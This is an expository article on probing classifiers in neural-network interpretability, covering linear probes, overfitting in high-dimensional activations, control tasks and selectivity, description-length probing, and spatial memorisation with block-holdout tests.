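# Probe overfitting and leakage: regularisation, pooling and locked test sets in interpretability studies

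## What a probe is and what its score is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out whether that activity carries information about some property, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request is harmful. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property in some form.

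*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces probing to about 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next few years, others applied the same method to translation systems, sentence encoders and image models. They wanted to find out what these networks had learned, because a network's accuracy on its own task gives little indication of this. Engineers now also use probes to flag dangerous behaviour and to find directions along which they can push a model's activations to change what it does.

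### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has 4,096 entries. Networks for images or sound work similarly, with an activation for each patch of the image or each time step.

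In a probing study, researchers freeze a network's weights, run labelled examples through the network and store the activations from one layer. When a label applies to a whole text, they often keep only the last token's activation, as a summary of everything before it. They then fit a classifier to predict the labels from the stored activations, and score it on examples not used in the fitting. They commonly repeat this for every layer.

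The classifier is usually linear. For a property with two values, such as true and false, a linear probe takes an activation h with d entries and computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a vector of d weights and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

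p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, so the points where w·h + b = 0 form the boundary between the two predicted classes. This boundary is a flat surface that divides the space of activations in two.

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make a loss as small as possible. With n training examples, and labels y equal to +1 or −1, the loss is

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

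The sum is small when every score has the same sign as its label and lies far from zero. The last term penalises large weights. In it, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how heavily they are penalised. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of this kind of probe, writes the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², which only rescales λ.

The activations of a deterministic network depend entirely on its input, so they cannot hold information that the input lacked (Sion, 2026, *Before the Choice*). A probe can show what form that information takes in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the linear probe as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible. Linear probes are deliberately weak. More powerful probes add one or more non-linear layers before the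 output and can detect more complicated patterns. Some researchers prefer them because they think the strongest probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present at all. However, a strong probe may compute the property itself from other information in the activations, which makes its success weaker evidence about the network.

### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on a threshold, normally a probability of one half, and on the mix of classes. If 95 per cent of requests are harmless, a classifier that labels every request harmless is 95 per cent accurate but detects none of the harmful ones.

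AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe gives two positive examples probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. The ranking is decent, but accuracy is only 50 per cent because the usual threshold of 0.5 is badly placed and puts 0.4 and 0.6 on the wrong sides.

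A probe's score means little on its own. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers have compared such scores to the frequency of the most common class, probes on simpler representations, and probes on a network with random weights. They have also used human performance, or a model built specifically for the property, as an upper bound.

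Any of these comparisons needs data that the probe has not already absorbed, and so a careful study divides its examples by role:

- training data, which fit the probe's weights w and b;
- validation data, which serve to choose its settings, such as λ or the layer;
- test data, which serve to score the finished probe.

Gao and colleagues put about 64 per cent of their examples in training, 16 per cent in validation and 20 per cent in test. They first put every entry of the activations on a common scale, using averages and spreads from the training examples only. They tried a range of values for λ, kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, refitted the probe on the training and validation data together, and scored it on the test data. They also used validation accuracy to pick any "best layer" they reported. The separate validation set matters because the best of many settings leads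 partly by luck, which inflates its score on the data used to choose it.

### Why probes overfit

A classifier overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Its training score then overstates how well it will do on new data. Probes are unusually prone to this because activations have many entries and there are often few labelled examples.

The problem has an exact form. Suppose a study has n examples with d-dimensional activations, and wants a probe that gives example i some target score tᵢ. The probe must satisfy n equations,

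w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ,

in d + 1 unknowns: the d weights and the bias. Write each activation as a row of numbers with a 1 added at the end for the bias. If n is at most d + 1 and no row is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every choice of targets. Set the target to +1 for each example in one class and −1 for each example in the other, and the solution separates the classes perfectly. Nothing in this argument depends on what the labels are. Points are in general position when every set of up to d + 1 such rows has this independence, and up to d + 1 points in general position are therefore separable under any labelling whatever.

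With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, a linear probe has 4,097 unknowns and only 1,000 equations to satisfy. Even if the labels are assigned by coin toss, it can fit all 1,000 without error, in infinitely many ways. On new examples with new coin-toss labels, it will be right half the time on average. Training accuracy of 100 per cent is therefore not evidence of anything in this setting, because the probe can reach it with any set of labels.

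Adding examples helps more slowly than one might hope. Thomas Cover counted the separable labellings in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof. For n points in general position, and N = d + 1 to allow for the bias, the count is

C(n, N) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose N−1) ]

For n ≤ N, this count equals 2ⁿ, the total number of possible labellings. At n = 2N, it is exactly half the total. A probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can therefore perfectly fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples. A perfect fit to random labels becomes unlikely only when there are well over 8,194 examples.

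Real activations need not be in general position. Two identical prompts, for instance, produce identical activations, and no probe can give them different labels. Separability is still common in practice. Gao and colleagues found the two classes linearly separable in 152 of the 168 layers they checked. Sion's main experiment had 2,625 training examples in 5,376 dimensions, few enough for an unrestricted linear probe to fit any two-class labelling of points in general position. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political censorship in language models, is a more extreme case, because it reports a probe's accuracy on the same 48 prompts that trained it, in up to thousands of dimensions. To address this difficulty, the study also trained identical probes on harmless topic pairs, such as food against technology, for comparison. If those probes do equally well, the political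 probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything special about politics.

Separable data are also the reason the loss needs its penalty. Suppose a probe classifies every training example correctly, with each score 2 units on the right side of zero. The average loss before the penalty is log(1 + exp(−2)), about 0.127. Doubling w and b leaves the predicted classes the same but lowers the loss to about 0.018. Doubling them again lowers it further, so without a penalty the weights can grow forever and the loss never reaches a minimum. The term λ‖w‖² stops this growth and gives a finite solution, but it does not guarantee that the solution carries over to new data.

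Held-out data reveal much of the overfitting in probes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether non-linear probes ranked the correct answer among their top ten guesses. Of the 591 probes that did so for at least 95 per cent of training examples, 426, or nearly three in four, did so for fewer than 10 per cent of test examples. Only 165 reached 50 per cent on the test examples.

Training probes on real activations with random labels gives the same result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether answers to medical questions are correct. With the true labels, their AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77. When the researchers shuffled the training labels and retrained the probes, it averaged 0.488, which is chance. They concluded that the original probes detected correctness and not some spurious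 structure, but the experiment cannot separate the two, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including spurious features. It shows that the activations had some real relation to the labels, but not whether that relation depended on correctness or a spurious feature.

### From a score to a conclusion

The reasoning behind most probing studies has this shape:

1. The probe scores well on held-out data.
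2. Nothing but the property explains the score.
3. Therefore the property is decodable from the activations, meaning that a probe can predict it from them.

A held-out score supports the opening premise directly, provided the test set is large enough and really was held out. But the probe predicts labels in a particular dataset. To draw conclusions about the property those labels are supposed to represent, a researcher has to rule out other explanations, and the score alone is not enough to do that. Early studies often skipped this step. Belinkov found that they treated good scores as signs of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the words. Some also took a low score to mean that the information was absent, when the probe may have been too weak or had too little data to find it.

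Showing that a property can be decoded from a layer does not show that the network uses it. A layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still find it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on tasks that did or did not require a given linguistic property, and their probes recovered it about equally well in both cases. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested for use by intervening in small networks that predict closing brackets in nested sequences. Their probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67 on the harder tasks, yet deleting the directions it relied on did not lower the network's accuracy. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket, by contrast, lowered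 accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. In a much larger model, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with a truth probe were among the 100 to which the model's answers were most sensitive. Unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not prove that the network ignores the information, however, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Someone using a probe as a monitor does not need to know whether the network uses the property, because the monitor only has to detect it.

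The premise that nothing but the property explains the score can fail in several ways:

- The probe may memorise which label goes with which word and meet the same words again in the test data, a possibility that researchers check with control tasks, whose labels are random but consistent.
- It may learn where in an image or a sequence each label tends to occur, and ignore the content there.
- It may rely on the wording, length or format of one dataset, as probes for malicious prompts apparently did in *False Sense of Security* (2025), where accuracy for one model fell from 99.6 per cent to 29.5 per cent on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests.
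- It may extract the property from traces of the input that survive in any network, which is one reason why Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing can yield plausible findings even when the network's weights are random.
- Information about the test data may leak into the probe or its design, for example through near-copies of test examples in the training data or through settings that the analysts chose by test score.
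- Luck may do the rest when a study reports the best of many layers: in the medical experiment with shuffled labels, the highest AUROC was 0.622.

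## How a probe can memorise labels, and how control tasks detect it

A probe can score well by memorising labels instead of reading the property from the activations. It can do this in two ways, and testing on ordinary held-out data reveals only one of them.

The one they expose is plain overfitting, in which the probe memorises individual examples and does no better than chance on new ones.

The other is memorising which label goes with each recurring item. Linguists count every occurrence of "dog" as the same word type. When researchers divide a corpus into training and test sentences, most of the common word types appear in both sets. A probe that can identify the word from its activation, and has memorised one part of speech for each word, will tag most of the test set correctly because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Despite its high test accuracy, such a probe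 has found only the identity of each word in the activations, and the network received that identity as input.

One remedy is to keep the test words out of the probe's training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, does this and argues that it makes further checks on memorisation unnecessary. Separating the words stops the probe from looking up whole words, but tokenisers cut unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, and the probe could still store something about each piece.

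### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how far a probe can get by lookup alone. For part-of-speech tagging, their method is as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each one, independently, with each tag as likely as it is in the real data.
3. Relabel the whole corpus, training and test, so that every occurrence of a word carries that word's random tag, whatever the context.
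4. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A small example has the training sentences "the dog barked" and "a cat slept", and the test sentences "the cat barked" and "a bird slept".

| Test word | Real tag | Control tag | In the training data? |
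|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb | yes |
| cat | noun | determiner | yes |
| barked | verb | verb | yes |
| a | determiner | noun | yes |
| bird | noun | noun | no |
| slept | verb | determiner | yes |

A probe that works purely by lookup gets the five familiar words right with either set of tags, and has to guess at "bird". Apart from that guess, its selectivity is zero. A probe that can tell nouns, verbs and determiners apart, but cannot distinguish words within each class, gets all six real tags right. On the control task it must give the same answer for both words in each class, so it gets at most three right. Its selectivity is at least 50 percentage points.

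Even a perfect lookup table can only guess the labels of words that don't occur in training, such as "bird". Control accuracy can therefore be at most the share of test words that also occur in training, plus the share guessed correctly from the rest.

Control tasks are built differently for other tasks, such as dependency edge prediction, where the probe must identify the word that each word grammatically depends on. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Researchers can also make random assignments for anything else that recurs, such as pairs of words or, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), positions in a chain of reasoning.

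### Selectivity in practice

Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 training sentences and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations through a weight matrix. The figures below are percentages on validation data, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

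| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
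| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the three probes are almost equally accurate, but the multilayer probes are more than 20 percentage points more accurate on random tags. Even the linear probe gets 71 per cent of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too. On dependency edges, the multilayer probes are more accurate, but it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from ELMo and how much from the probes' extra capacity.

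Dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. At a rate of 40 per cent it helped the linear and bilinear probes, but it lowered the selectivity of both multilayer part-of-speech probes. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises a label for each word also does well on test sentences, so there is little gap to narrow. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. Smaller training sets also helped with parts of speech, as did well-chosen penalties on the weights, especially for dependency edges.

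A control task can also expose shortcuts other than word lookup. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, one task was to name the colour of an object. For one model, a non-linear probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4 per cent of the time, but it reached 88.2 per cent with control labels. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses can cover most of them without using the input. The selectivity check rejected this result and five similar ones that would have passed on raw scores alone.

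### Can only the probe learn a control task?

The argument for selectivity has three steps:

1. The control labels are random, so the network cannot have encoded them.
2. Therefore only the probe can learn the control task, and control accuracy measures the probe's own capacity to memorise.
3. If the probe does much better on the real task, the difference comes from the activations.

A probe can look up a word's label only if it can identify the word from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest this. With the same linear probe, control accuracy was 71.2 per cent on ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2 per cent on its second, and 75.7 per cent when they passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network. They proposed that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, which might explain why that layer is slightly worse for tagging (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but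 more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption that control-task accuracy depends only on the probe. Their method has no separate classifier. They give the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question, put 200 trainable vectors in front, and take the model's next-token prediction as the label. GPT-2's own weights stay frozen. The method reached 94.28 per cent on real part-of-speech tags and 74.48 per cent on the control task. When they reset GPT-2's weights at random, control accuracy fell to 7.66 per cent, barely better than the 6.58 per cent from always guessing the most common tag. Control accuracy therefore depended on the model's weights as well as the probe.

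Ordinary probes showed the same effect as trainable vectors of this kind. With the reset, control accuracy fell from 69.58 to 45.71 per cent for a multilayer probe and from 48.75 to 35.76 per cent for a linear one. These drops are smaller, but they are better evidence because the classifier is separate from the network. The trainable vectors work through the network's own layers, so one could object that the method is hardly a probe in the usual sense.

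Selectivity is a fair way to compare probes on the same activations, but it is unreliable for comparing layers or networks. A layer can become more selective simply because word identity has become harder to read. This matters because researchers still use selectivity to measure what a network has learned. For example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) track it across 19 training checkpoints of two language models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*.

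Control tasks still support a weaker argument. If a probe does badly on the control task, it could not have scored well on the real task by word lookup alone when using the same activations, wherever its capacity comes from. A probe that does well on the control task could have used word lookup on the real task, but it may not have.

### Simple or complex probes?

Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, which supported a common preference for simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued instead that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex.

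Their argument starts from what probing is meant to measure. Let T be the label and R the activation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The information that the activation carries about the label is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe gives an estimate. Its average loss, in bits, is

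loss = H(T|R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. It follows that H(T) − loss is at most I(T;R). Every probe underestimates the information on average, and the best probe does so least. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has "just learned the task", because a probe can only learn the task from activations that carry the information.

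Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. A table with no trained weights can solve them by returning the tag that the word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one control tag.

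They preferred to compare the network with word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The language model BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and context-free fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. This suggests that looking up the word is enough to remove most of the uncertainty in the real task, which is the worry that led to control tasks. The estimates are rough, though. In Turkish, BERT appeared to carry less information than fastText, which their theory rules out because the word can in principle be recovered from BERT's activation.

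The bigger problem is that, under this theory, activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, provided different sentences always give different activations. The same would be true of many untrained networks, so the amount of information doesn't show what a network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and concede that people who prefer simple probes may really care about how easily information can be extracted, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) later chose its probes by the same rule, while acknowledging that the rule didn't match its aim of studying how information is spread across neurons.

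Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the original question in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They rewrote the loss as H(T) − I(T;R) + KL and pointed out that it can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe fits well. This matters when comparing two networks, because the one with less information may have the better-fitting probe. The bound still holds because KL cannot be negative, so a low loss always requires informative activations.

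They also claimed that control tasks and comparisons with randomised activations are equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, which is false when each word has a fixed label and the activations reveal the word. Their experiments also give the claim little support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion were similar, but all of these correlations were weak.

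### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With two equally likely classes, a useless probe needs 1 bit per label, and a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.15 bits. Bob does not start with the trained probe, so the total must also account for the bits needed to convey it.

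One method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights explicitly. The other, the online code, avoids sending them:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels at full price, which is log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, from the same random seed.
3. Alice uses that probe's probabilities to send the next block, which brings the total to 0.2 per cent.
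4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat with blocks of growing size until Bob has all the labels.

If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode. Arbitrary word labels continue to take many bits for longer, because a probe can't learn a word's label until that word has appeared in the training data.

On ELMo's context-free embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 per cent on real tags and 96.3 per cent on random control tags, so by accuracy the control task looks better encoded. The online code reverses this ranking, with a description length of 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. On the first contextual layer, the gap was much wider, at 96 against 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer, and accuracy favoured the control task in eight of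 them, while description length favoured it in none. The variational code also prunes units that the probe does not need. On the first contextual layer, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

This settles much of the dispute, because it lets researchers use a complex probe while penalising its complexity. They must still choose the family of probes and the amount of data, and both affect the result. A short code also does not prove that a probe reads grammar in context. The embedding layer contains no context, so its short code for the real tags must come from the words themselves.

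Researchers still use description-length probes, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Barez and colleagues recommend them for weighing accuracy against complexity, but by default they advise using the simplest adequate probe and reporting a control task.

### Three controls that are easily confused

Researchers use "control task" and "random labels" loosely, for procedures that test different things:

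- **Consistent random labels.** Every "dog" gets the same random tag, in training and in test. This is the control task proper, and it measures how well a probe can do by looking up recurring items.
- **Labels shuffled per example.** One "dog" may be a verb and the next a determiner. In the version in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers permute the training labels and leave the activations and test labels alone. The probe should then score at chance, and a clearly higher score suggests a fault such as leakage.
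- **Untrained weights.** The labels are real, but the activations come from a network of the same design with random weights. This measures how much the probe can get from the input and the architecture, without anything the network learned.

Shuffling labels per example breaks every link between inputs and labels, so it cannot detect a probe that memorises a label for each word, and a probe of any capacity should fail on it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) overlooks this. It uses probes to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. Its attention probe is 88 per cent accurate and its linear probe 32 per cent, which raises the question of whether the attention probe computes part of the answer itself. The study trained the same kind of probe on random labels, found that it could not predict the model's answer better than chance, and concluded that the original probe reads out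 information without extra computation. But a probe that did a lot of computation would also have failed with random labels.

Fixed random labels can test for memorisation only if the same items appear in both the training and test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D, and calculates selectivity by subtracting the probe's accuracy on these answers from its accuracy on the real ones. If each question appears only once, the probe never sees a test question in training, so the answers it memorised don't help on the test. Its control accuracy should then be about 25 per cent however much it can memorise, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real answers minus chance.

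Probes often score surprisingly well on untrained networks, because random weights scramble the input without erasing the information in it. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained small language models on synthetic stories and probed them for each story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature. When they reset all the weights of their 35-million-parameter model, the probes still reached a relative accuracy of about 40 per cent. When they kept the trained weights but disabled attention, which carries information between tokens, the figure was 50 to 80 per cent. They fairly concluded that training had produced useful representations, but a good part of the raw score did not depend on training.

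The choice of which weights to randomise affects what a baseline measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that randomised a small language model's later layers but kept its trained word embeddings. Probes for spatial information still explained about 38 per cent of the variance at the last layer. This baseline isolates what the later layers add, while randomising all the weights isolates the effect of training as a whole.

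The choice of control depends on the task. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used a word-level control task for parts of speech in six languages. They could not use one for news topics, because no single word in an article can carry the random label, and could not easily use one for named entities, which may span several words. For those two tasks, they compared the trained models with untrained networks.

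A probe can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) used linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the activations of a network that designs molecules, and checked them with both shuffled labels and an untrained network. Probes on the untrained network predicted every property essentially as well as probes on the trained one, and the scores for drug-likeness were within 0.005 of each other. Shuffled labels could not have revealed this, because the activations did contain the chemical information, which came from the description of the molecule given as input.

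## Probes that learn location instead of content

Spatial memorisation occurs when a probe succeeds by learning which locations or regions go with which label, and ignores the content that the label names. For example, the boats in a collection of photographs may mostly be near the bottom and the birds near the top. A probe that has learned only this will tell boats from birds fairly well without using anything about how either looks.

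A probe can learn location instead of content in three ways. It may associate a label with a fixed position in the input. It may learn where places are from its training labels, such as the latitude of each country, and so produce a map that the network does not contain. Or it may work out an object's location from information scattered across the network, so that researchers credit the network with a calculation the probe did.

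### Separate weights for every place

An image network with a 14 × 14 grid of patches might produce 196 activation vectors of 768 entries each, but a linear probe takes a single vector as input. Flattening joins the 196 vectors end to end into one with 196 × 768 = 150,528 entries, so the probe has 150,528 weights per class. With a bias term, the probe can fit any two-class labelling of up to 150,529 images whose flattened vectors are in general position.

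The probe also learns separate weights for each patch, so what it learns about dogs in one patch does not carry over to the others.

In a small example, each image is a 2 × 2 grid of patches, and each patch has two numbers. The first measures how strongly the patch shows an object of any kind. The second is positive for dogs and negative for cats. A patch with a dog has the activation (2, 1), a patch with a cat has (2, −1), and an empty patch has (0, 0). The training images contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, with every dog at the upper left and every cat at the lower right. A linear probe with the usual penalty then learns a bias of zero and weights proportional to the dog's flattened vector minus the cat's. That difference is (2, 1) at the upper left, (−2, 1) at the lower right, and zero in the other two patches.

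| Test image | Score, up to a common scale | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, upper left | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | dog |
| Cat, lower right | 2×(−2) + (−1)×1 = −5 | cat |
| Dog, lower right | 2×(−2) + 1×1 = −3 | cat |
| Cat, upper left | 2×2 + (−1)×1 = 3 | dog |
| Dog, upper right | 0 | undecided |

The probe has learned something about content, because the weight on the dog-or-cat number has the right sign at both corners. But in training, the presence of an object at the upper left predicts "dog" perfectly, and the number for presence is larger, so it gets the larger weight. When a dog appears at the lower right, its presence there counts toward "cat" and outweighs the content. An object at the upper right doesn't affect the probe's output, because that patch was empty in every training image. A probe on the average of the four activations would get all five images right, since averaging removes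 the location.

A random split does not expose the problem, because the dogs are at the upper left in the test images too. Shuffling the training labels cannot detect shortcuts like this either. The researcher needs test images with the animals in other places, either new photographs or shifted copies of the old ones.

If the animals' positions vary across training images, the shortcut disappears, but the flattened probe then has to learn what a dog looks like separately in each patch. With 1,000 dogs, each in one random patch of a 14 × 14 grid, there are only about five examples per patch. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) describes how flattened linear classifiers in general struggle to identify the relevant features when the signal's location varies from sample to sample.

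### Probes that supply the map

Probes can also predict geographic location. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 language models and kept the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. On test places, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. The plotted predictions looked like a map of the world.

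They also saw how a probe could draw such a map from a network that had none. Suppose the network has a separate feature for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe can then compute

latitude ≈ Σ (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

where the sum runs over all countries. This puts every place at the centre of its country, which is close enough for a high R². The network would carry the information that Lyon is in France and Nairobi in Kenya, but nothing about where France and Kenya are. The probe would have learned that from the training labels. It would do equally well if someone gave each country a random latitude, much as a probe can learn a random tag for each word.

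To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark used block holdout. They fitted the probe on places in every country but one, then scored it on places in the missing country. They repeated this for each country, and for the states, boroughs and time periods in their other datasets. If the country features are unrelated, the training data gives the probe no basis for weighting the missing country's feature, so the probe cannot locate places there.

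They applied the same reasoning to types of entity. A probe might add up one direction for the latitudes of cities and another for those of natural landmarks, even if the network has no shared representation of latitude. So they also held out whole types from the probe's training data, such as all the natural landmarks.

Both tests used proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all predictions that fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Random predictions give 0.5, and lower is better. The figures below are for the largest model, Llama-2-70B.

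| Dataset | Block | Block in training | Block held out | Type in training | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
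| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Holding out a country more than doubled the error, but it stayed far below 0.5. Holding out a New York borough raised the error close to chance. Holding out centuries barely affected the probes for time, though this is a milder test because most held-out centuries have training data from centuries on both sides.

The probes tended to place a country held out of training in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They conceded that the results did not fully rule out membership features, because a model may also have features for larger regions. For example, a feature for Western Europe would let a probe place an unseen France roughly where it belongs.

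These early results on models from 2023 lacked a comparison with something simpler. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had already compared older language models with Word2Vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Using data on 3,527 cities, the study measured how much a probe reduced the average error in kilometres compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a small non-linear probe, the reduction was 67 per cent for Word2Vec, 58 per cent for a large version of BERT (the best language model) and 42 per cent for GPT-2. With a linear probe, however, large BERT did better than Word2Vec, with a reduction of 56 per cent against 50. The probes' average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is only precise enough to identify a city's continent.

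Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this baseline to the places Gurnee and Tegmark had used. Averaging the fixed vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which separate places that share a name, gave 0.79. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.90 on the same places, so it clearly added something beyond the fixed vectors. The entry vectors had an advantage, though, because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place, which the language model had to infer from the name.

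Barenholtz also measured how much of the score country membership could explain. A predictor given only each place's true country, which always predicted the average location of that country's training places, had an R² of 0.96, higher than any probe in either study. An R² of 0.9 is therefore no evidence that a model represents where places lie within a country. To test for that, Barenholtz correlated predicted and true positions within countries. For Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and for the averaged word vectors it was about 0.05.

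Barenholtz also held out a whole continent, which is relevant to the objection about regional features. R² fell from between 0.48 and 0.89 on random splits to below zero for every representation, meaning that the probes did worse than guessing the average location of the held-out places. This suggests that the earlier success with held-out countries depended on their neighbours. The models could still contain a map, because if the map is curved inside the network, a linear probe fitted to one part may not fit another.

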